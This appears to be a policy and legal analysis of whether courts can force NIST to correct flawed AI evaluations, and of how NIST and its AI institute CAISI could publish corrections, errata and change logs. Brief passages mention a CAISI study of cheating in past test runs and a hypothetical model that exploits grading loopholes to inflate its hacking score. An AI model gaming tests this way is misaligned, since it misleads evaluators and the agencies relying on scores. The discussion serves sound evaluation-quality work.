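The Act's wording leaves some room to argue that affected people have a right to a correction. Congress told OMB to make each agency set up a procedure "allowing affected persons to seek and obtain correction", and "obtain" suggests more than a right to a reply. But Congress also made agencies report the complaints they receive to OMB, and it did not mention the courts. By 2006, according to Copeland, the Justice Department had filed a brief arguing that the Act does not permit judicial review, and two district courts had reached much the same conclusion.

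### Four rulings from the appeals courts

In May 2003, the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked a federal health institute to correct its statements that eating less salt lowers everyone's blood pressure. They believed this was true only of some groups, and wanted the raw data from two studies that the institute had partly funded. The institute refused, and they sued. The 4th Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and several nearby states, upheld the dismissal of the suit. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*, Luttig (2006) wrote that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties". Because the plaintiffs had no right that the institute could have violated, they had no injury that gave them standing to sue.

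The court did not consider whether a business that lost sales would have standing, because the only injuries before it were missing data and wrong statements. Copeland summarized the decision as holding that the Act does not permit judicial review, but only the district judge had ruled that.

The second case concerned money that the Agriculture Department collected from tobacco companies to compensate farmers for the end of price supports. Prime Time, a maker of small cigars, asked the department to disclose and correct the data behind its charges, and the department never replied. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the company's claim in *Single Stick, Inc. v. Johanns* (2009) because the Act gives no individual a right to a correction. The D.C. Circuit upheld that result for a different reason in *Prime Time International Company v. Vilsack* (Rogers, 2010). Setting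 a company's charge is an adjudication, and OMB's guidelines exclude information limited to adjudications.

Rogers also called OMB's guidelines "binding", but used them to rule for the agency and did not decide whether outsiders could enforce them. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (CRE), a group with industry funding, overstated the ruling in *D.C. Circuit Beats 9th Circuit to the Punch* (2010), which relied on the word "binding" to announce that the Act was now subject to judicial review.

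The 9th Circuit, which covers the western states, left the question open. In 2009 a jury convicted W. Scott Harkonen, the former head of a drug company, of wire fraud over a press release about a clinical trial. The Justice Department then said in its own press release that he had lied about the trial's results. Harkonen asked for a retraction, and the department refused. *Harkonen v. United States Department of Justice* (Noonan, 2015) held that OMB and the department could reasonably exclude press releases from their guidelines. The court expressly declined to decide whether anyone can get judicial review of information that the guidelines do cover.

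Noonan deferred to the agencies' reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abolished in 2024. A new plaintiff could therefore ask a judge to review an agency's exclusions without that deference. The advantage may be small, because judges still give weight to an agency's definition if Congress delegated the job of writing it, and Rogers had found that Congress did so here. But Congress delegated that job to OMB, so the delegation argument helps NIST least where its exclusions are wider than OMB's.

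The most relevant case was against NIST. Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth and 18 individuals sued after NIST refused in 2020 to correct its report on 7 World Trade Center. Relatives of victims said the report denied them closure, and engineers said it had eroded their trust in research institutions. The group had also spent several hundred thousand dollars on a study to rebut the report. In *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo*, McFadden (2022) found that all these injuries came from not getting information that no statute entitled the plaintiffs to receive. The plaintiffs also alleged that NIST had broken its own correction procedure, but McFadden held that a procedural error does not give a plaintiff standing to sue without a separate, concrete harm.

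The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2023. It repeated its 2015 statement that the Act creates no rights in third parties, which largely contradicts CRE's interpretation, and it described the guidelines as "internal standards". It added that a court could not have remedied the group's injury anyway, because courts can order an agency to do only what the law requires, and NIST had already published the report required by a separate law on building collapses. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

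This ruling also has limits. The judges chose not to publish it as a full opinion, so it carries less weight as precedent. None of the plaintiffs was a company that had lost customers because of NIST's findings.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

No recent ruling appears to have made IQA corrections enforceable. Such a ruling was most likely to come from the litigation over the Energy Department's 2025 climate report, but the court decided that case under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the department had set up a working group of five people known for skepticism of climate science. The EPA cited the group's report when it proposed to rescind its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. According to E&E News' *Biden EPA official challenges legality of DOE climate report*, Chris Frey, a former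 head of research at the EPA, filed a request for correction.

Two advocacy groups sued instead under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many groups that advise the government to work openly. In January 2026 the court declared that the working group was subject to that law. It accepted the release of the working group's records as a sufficient remedy, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The records could help the plaintiffs challenge the report, but they did not get a corrected version.

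A company challenging an agency's refusal to correct information can get further in court under a stronger statute. In *Dreamland Baby Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), a maker of weighted sleep sacks for infants sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia after the commission refused to retract a line on its website advising parents not to use weighted blankets or swaddles. The judge dismissed most of the company's claims but let it pursue its claim that the commission had acted arbitrarily. The commission's statute requires it to have procedures to ensure that its safety information is accurate, and to publish a retraction if it finds that it has released misleading information about a product. Congress has imposed no comparable duty on NIST for AI evaluations.

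In March 2026, the same court dismissed *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a suit by environmental groups over data tools that agencies had removed from their websites. The groups relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which the IQA amended. The judge held that the Act requires agencies to give fair access to what they have published, but not to publish anything in particular. The judge also applied a recent Supreme Court ruling that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to counter a government action. However, an organization may have standing if the government directly interferes with its "core business activities", which may help a company that has lost sales.

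### A developer with a wrong score

If NIST refuses to correct the 42% score from the earlier example, where a contractor's software left the model at the wrong reasoning setting, the developer would have a much stronger claim to standing than the salt groups or the 9/11 plaintiffs had. Two customers cited the score when they chose another model, so the developer can show lost revenue and connect it to the report. A judge might doubt that a correction would bring those customers back, but it could plausibly help the developer win future ones.

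The developer would probably still lose. A CAISI report is final in the everyday sense, but it does not forbid anyone from using the model or impose any duty on the developer. In 2002 the 4th Circuit refused for the same reason to review an EPA report on secondhand smoke, even though the tobacco industry complained that the report influenced other people's decisions.

The developer could instead challenge NIST's refusal to make the correction, which is the last step in the agency's procedure. It would argue that the refusal has legal consequences because the developer is entitled to a correction. But that is true only if the IQA creates a right, which the 4th and D.C. Circuits have both denied. Another obstacle is that OMB and NIST both say agencies should make corrections "where appropriate". Some courts have concluded from OMB's phrase that the decision is up to the agency, according to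 *Government Misinformation* (Bakst, 2021).

The outcome could depend on where a company sues. A company may generally sue a federal agency where the agency is based, where the events took place or where the company has its main office, so a developer in San Francisco could sue in the 9th Circuit, where the question is still open. Z.ai is based in Beijing and would probably have to sue in Washington or in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. The precedents in both places are against it.

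### Suing over a later decision

A developer has a better chance if a government decision relied on the faulty finding. Prime Time, for example, also challenged the charges themselves and partly won. Rogers sent them back to the Agriculture Department, mainly because the tobacco statute did not clearly require the department's method of calculation. Prime Time's share of the cigar market was between 4.81% and 7.78% in the department's figures, but between 1.05% and 2.5% in retail sales data. Rogers accepted the department's reason for not using the retail data but called the discrepancy "troubling", and left open whether the data might matter in the new decision.

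The judge in the climate case, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, pointed to the same route. Young (2025) refused an emergency order partly because the plaintiffs could later challenge any final agency action that relied on the report. At the time, the EPA had cited the report only in a proposed rule.

The clearest case for an AI evaluation would be a purchasing ban. Suppose the Defense Department barred its contractors from using the developer's model and gave the 42% score as its main reason. The ban would have legal consequences, and the developer could argue that the department acted arbitrarily by relying on a test run at the wrong setting. Courts normally judge a decision by the evidence the agency had at the time, so the developer should send the department its own test results before the ban takes effect. The judge would decide whether the department reasonably relied on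 the score, not whether the score met the IQA's standards. Even if the developer won, NIST could leave its report online unchanged.

Such a suit is much weaker if officials would have barred the model anyway, for instance because its developer is Chinese. The developer of an open-weight model may also struggle to show an injury, because it may earn nothing when an agency downloads the model.

Export controls are harder to challenge than purchasing bans. In 2018, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from review under the APA. A developer would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and would have little opportunity to dispute a benchmark score in either argument. Anthropic would have faced this difficulty in any suit over the June 2026 controls on its models.

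If a private company drops a model because of a CAISI report, the model's developer has no later government decision to challenge. Noonan noted that nobody can sue the government for publishing inaccurate or even defamatory information unless a statute allows it. A developer could therefore lose most of its American customers because of a mistaken score and have no good case against anyone in the government.

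### Should courts enforce the quality rules?

One argument for keeping courts out is that the Act, as Noonan described it, created an administrative system for agencies and OMB to monitor and improve the quality of information. Opening every government statistic to lawsuits would have been a major change, and Congress is unlikely to have made it without a hearing or any mention of courts. Lawsuits would also make the Act more useful for delaying regulation, which its critics feared from the start. In *Wishful Thinking on the Right*, the Center for Progressive Reform welcomed the *Salt Institute* ruling as a defeat for businesses that had hoped to use the Act this way.

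Bakst, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that agencies will not take the Act seriously unless they might have to defend themselves in court. The Freedom of Information Act already lets people sue an agency that withholds records, and Bakst wants Congress to let them also sue an agency that refuses to correct information. Judges would check whether the evidence reasonably supported the agency's statements, without second-guessing its policies. Bakst acknowledges that agencies have made some corrections without a court order, including to information on smokeless tobacco and bicycle helmets.

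The courts have probably interpreted the current Act correctly, but Bakst is right that the system is weak. Bernstein had convincing evidence against NIST's Classic McEliece figure, but nobody outside the agency could make it reconsider. To address this, Congress could let judges decide only whether an agency had checked the records it held and answered the requester's main evidence, and send the request back if it had not. Judges would not have to settle scientific disputes.

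Even that reform would do little for AI developers unless the courts acted quickly, because AI models soon go out of date. The salt groups waited nearly three years from their petition to the 4th Circuit's ruling, and the World Trade Center dispute took four years from the request to the Supreme Court's refusal. Dreamland waited about ten months just to learn that part of its case could continue.

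## Revising or withdrawing a published finding

The courts are unlikely to make NIST correct an evaluation, so corrections depend mostly on NIST's willingness to make them. Its quality guidelines describe how it handles outsiders' requests for correction but contain no procedure for errors that its own staff find. An agency can correct a finding in several ways, and can combine them.

| Form | What readers see | What it suits |
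|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | At most a new date on the page | A spelling mistake or a broken link |
| Dated change note | The corrected text, with a line on what changed and when | A wrong number that no conclusion depends on |
| Erratum | A list of errors, or a corrected copy that identifies them | Mistakes that could confuse readers but leave the findings intact |
| Replacement version | A new numbered version, with the old one still available | A wrong score that changes a conclusion |
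| Withdrawal | A notice on the old report that gives the reason | A finding that no longer has a sound basis |
| Notice to users | A letter or email to people who relied on the finding | An error that could change someone's decision |

NIST's list of possible corrective measures includes letters, telephone calls, press releases, website postings, and correcting or withdrawing the information. The choice depends on the size of the error, how much it affects the use of the information, and the information's nature and timeliness. NIST does not promise to mark what it changed or to keep the old version available, so changing a score without notice would not clearly break its guidelines. It would still be bad practice, because anyone who had quoted the old score would seem to have misquoted it, and an agency that had relied on it would have no reason to check it again.

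### Errata and withdrawals in NIST's technical series

NIST has much more exact rules for its technical series, the numbered reports that its research library publishes. Under the procedure in NIST (2020), the library may simply replace a file during the first 10 days after publication, but only to fix things like spelling, grammar or formatting. After that, even a small fix requires an errata update or a new revision.

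An errata update can clear up an ambiguity but cannot change substantive technical information. New data that change a result require a revision. A wrong benchmark score would therefore probably need a revision, even if only one digit in a table was wrong.

NIST gives each version its own DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the document, and keeps every version available there. Since August 2022, a PDF may have a button that leads to the version's current status, so someone who opens an old copy can find the newer one. To withdraw a report, the library adds a cover page with the reason and the details of any replacement, and normally keeps the report online behind that page. Authors can review an older report and have the library mark it as current on a given date, which would be useful for AI evaluations because they age quickly.

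CAISI's evaluations of particular models probably fall outside this system. Read literally, the procedure's definition of the series could include them, but the procedure works through the research library, and NIST states that every publication in the series gets a DOI. The GLM-5.2 report does not show one on its cover. That report cites CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation with a link to an ordinary file on NIST's website. If NIST replaced the file, the same link would lead to the new text, and readers would have no sign of the change.

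CAISI's guidance on how to evaluate models appears in the technical series but its evaluations do not, so NIST has better version control for the guidance than for the results. Moving the evaluations into the series would fix that, but it could also let NIST reject correction requests on the same ground it used to reject Bernstein's. NIST could avoid this by applying the library's rules to its web reports instead, or by stating that evaluations in the series remain open to correction requests.

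### Update dates on CAISI's pages

NIST's DeepSeek announcement lists a release date of September 30, 2025, and an update date of November 20. CAISI released its page on Kimi K2 Thinking on December 12, 2025, and the page lists an update date of January 9, 2026. Neither page has a change note.

NIST puts update dates on pages of every kind, including its quality guidelines, so these dates do not show that NIST corrected a finding. An update may be nothing more than a new link. The November date is also for the announcement, and may not apply to the full DeepSeek evaluation, which is a separate file. But without a saved copy of the earlier page, a reader cannot tell whether NIST changed a link or a score. NIST could make this clear by adding one line, such as "Link repaired; no results changed."

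CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has a July 8 cover date but includes a market value from July 17. NIST released the report on July 17, so the value looks like a last-minute edit rather than a silent change to a published finding. A version number and the date of the final text would have made that clear.

CAISI sometimes explains changes well. On the Kimi K2 page, it warns that the censorship scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek evaluation, because it had since added questions to the test. But the DeepSeek announcement has no such note, so only readers of the later page learn about the difference.

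Eight days after the DeepSeek announcement's last update, CAISI posted a study of cheating in its past test runs, which covered Cybench, CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Two weeks later, CAISI published a Kimi K2 page that included GPT-5's scores on all three benchmarks but didn't mention the study. The DeepSeek announcement doesn't link to it either. CAISI could state in a dated note on each page whether the published scores include any of the affected runs.

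### When a benchmark fails after publication

A benchmark can also lose its value after a report comes out. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software bugs. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500 of them. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI asked experienced engineers to audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of those problems had serious faults. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite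 parts of some problems or their official solutions, which means the models had seen that material in training.

Faulty tests lower scores, and contamination raises the scores of models that remember the answers. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. A model that failed all of these could score at most 83.6%, or 85.5% on CAISI's 489-problem version if the 11 missing problems were all faulty. Yet in July 2026 CAISI reported scores of 89.6% for Mythos Preview and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. These models probably passed some of the faulty problems, either by guessing the missing details or by remembering them. CAISI may instead have given partial credit, since its description of the scoring doesn't rule this out.

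CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in its GLM-5.2 report almost five months after OpenAI's announcement, without mentioning the audit. This had little effect on its conclusions about GLM-5.2, because CAISI based its main criticism of the model's coding on PortBench. The comparison between American models depends more on the choice of test. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 87.1 to 81.0, but GPT-5.5 won on PortBench by 78.0 to 60.7. Both gaps are more than 2.5 times their standard errors. The tests measure different skills, so both results could be right, but a reader who knew about the contamination would have good reason to give the SWE-bench Verified result less weight.

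CAISI had a sensible reason to keep the benchmark. Many older models have scores on it, and a trend line needs some tests that old and new models share. CAISI could have kept the benchmark and disclosed the problem by citing the audit under its results table and showing the trend with and without SWE-bench Verified.

NIST judges accuracy as of the date of release, so OpenAI's audit does not make the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation a breach of the quality guidelines. The GLM-5.2 report is harder to defend because the benchmark's faults were public by then, and NIST must disclose the limitations of outside information. The guidelines do not settle whether NIST is still disseminating the DeepSeek evaluation by keeping the file online, as a critic could argue. Either way, a dated note linking to the audit would be enough for that evaluation, unless one of its conclusions depended mainly on the failed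 benchmark.

Switching to a new benchmark does not always solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, based on an audit in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. OpenAI retracted its recommendation, so an evaluator who had promptly followed it would have had to change benchmarks twice.

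A good change log makes revisions much easier to follow. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, is labeled "Flawed" at the top. In the page's log, Epoch AI records the date and version number of each change and whether it should affect scores. When Epoch AI overhauled its agent software and token limits in February 2026 for version 2.0.0, it tested key models again and removed older results from its default chart. The next day it fixed an error in how it counted Google models' tokens and explained why no existing scores should change. Each entry is only a few sentences long, so even an institute as small as CAISI could keep a similar log.

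### How one faulty task set spreads

Suppose a contractor delivers a private set of 100 hacking tasks of about equal difficulty, and the grading programs for ten of them have a loophole. A model solves 50 of the other 90 tasks fairly. It would not have solved any of the ten fairly, but it exploits the loophole in each and scores 60%.

On CAISI's capability scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. The model's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so its estimated ability on these tasks alone is too high by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, which is roughly two months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. If the set accounts for half of the cyber estimate, that estimate is too high by about 35 points, or a month. In an overall score that weights five areas equally, the error is only about 7 points, or a week. The fault therefore matters most for the estimate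 of hacking ability, which NIST bought the tasks to measure.

The error also affects other models' scores, because the loopholes cause CAISI's statistical model to underestimate the difficulty of ten tasks. A later model that fails those tasks without using the loopholes will then look weaker than it is. A task that no model can pass does less harm, because it doesn't favor any of them.

A faulty benchmark can also affect trend lines after CAISI drops it from the results table. The trend charts in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report still use results from six older benchmarks that are not in the table, including Cybench and CVE-Bench.

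| Where the fault has an effect | What NIST should do |
|---|---|
| The report that first used the tasks | Publish a replacement version with a corrected score |
| Later reports that repeat the score | Add a dated note, or publish a replacement version if a comparison reverses |
| Trend charts based on many benchmarks | Recalculate them without the ten tasks and state how far each estimate moved |
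| Decisions by other agencies | Send the new score to every agency that NIST knows used the old one |

NIST could do most of this within days if it kept a register of which reports used which version of each task set. Without one, staff would have to search old test records and might miss a report.

### A setup error in Britain and invented sources in Australia

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a result that it knew had a flaw. The test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network and built it with SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

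AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the result and disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test was meant to find out whether models could discover and exploit a way through such a network by themselves, so the error weakens the result. It does not refute the result, however, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the access alone was not enough.

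The institute appears to have found the error itself, and readers learned of the error and the result at the same time. SpecterOps helped build the network, but that is not evidence that the firm made the error. No refund has been publicly reported. Repeating a test like this costs little in model usage, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

Deloitte's errors in Australia took longer to become public and cost more. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the firm to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Deloitte's report was published on July 4, 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. An academic named Rudge found about 20 errors. They included a nonexistent book and an invented quotation from a judge, according to ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund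 Australian government over AI-generated errors in report*.

An academic, presumably Rudge, contacted a journalist, who told DEWR about the problem. DEWR called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond the same day. On August 27, DEWR forwarded another query from the journalist, this time about the report's citations of court cases.

Deloitte then corrected its work, and a notice in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), one of the review's two main documents, gives the dates of the old and new versions. Deloitte wrote that it had corrected citations and made the text clearer, and that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the findings. That was a bold claim, because the review assessed whether the department was complying with the law, and Deloitte had made up a judge's words. The first corrections also seem to have been incomplete, because the department replaced the main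 report again on February 3, 2026. The notice for that change, in DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), does not list what changed.

Deloitte apologized to the head of the department in October (Deloitte, 2025). It refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. The public therefore paid for most of a report whose sources the department had evidently not checked well enough. Senator Barbara Pocock thought Deloitte should return the whole amount.

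### What the notice and the contract should contain

A sound correction notice states what was wrong, what the right figure is, which conclusions change, what caused the error, who found it and where else it appears. For the earlier hypothetical case of a 42% score that resulted from a wrong reasoning setting, NIST could write:

> Correction, June 4. Version 1 of this report gave the model a score of 42% on the coding test and stated that it ran at maximum reasoning. The model ran at the default setting because of a fault in software that a contractor wrote for NIST. The model's developer found the error. At maximum reasoning, the model scores 54%, which moves it from fifth place to third. NIST has checked the report's other scores and found no similar fault. One later report repeated the old score, and NIST has corrected it. Version 1 remains available.

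NIST needs the contractor's cooperation to write such a notice, and it should secure that cooperation before any fault appears. A contract for evaluation tasks should include these terms:

1. The contractor delivers the grading software, version history and validation results along with the tasks, so that NIST can trace a fault itself.
2. The contractor reports any fault within five working days of learning about it, even if another customer found it and even after the contract ends.
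3. NIST can call on the contractor for repairs for two years after delivery. Analygence's order was for one year of labor, so a later repair might otherwise require a new order.
4. The contractor pays to repair faults that were present at delivery and refunds the price of tasks it cannot repair.
5. NIST may publish the fault and name the contractor, which may comment on the notice but not block it.
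6. NIST may show private tasks to an outside checker who signs a confidentiality agreement.

The payment term needs care, because a contractor that expects a large bill for repairs has a reason to hide its mistakes. NIST could share the cost of repairs when the contractor reports a fault promptly, and charge the contractor the full cost when someone else finds a fault it already knew about. Firms would probably raise their prices to cover the risk of repairs, so NIST would get somewhat fewer tasks for its money.
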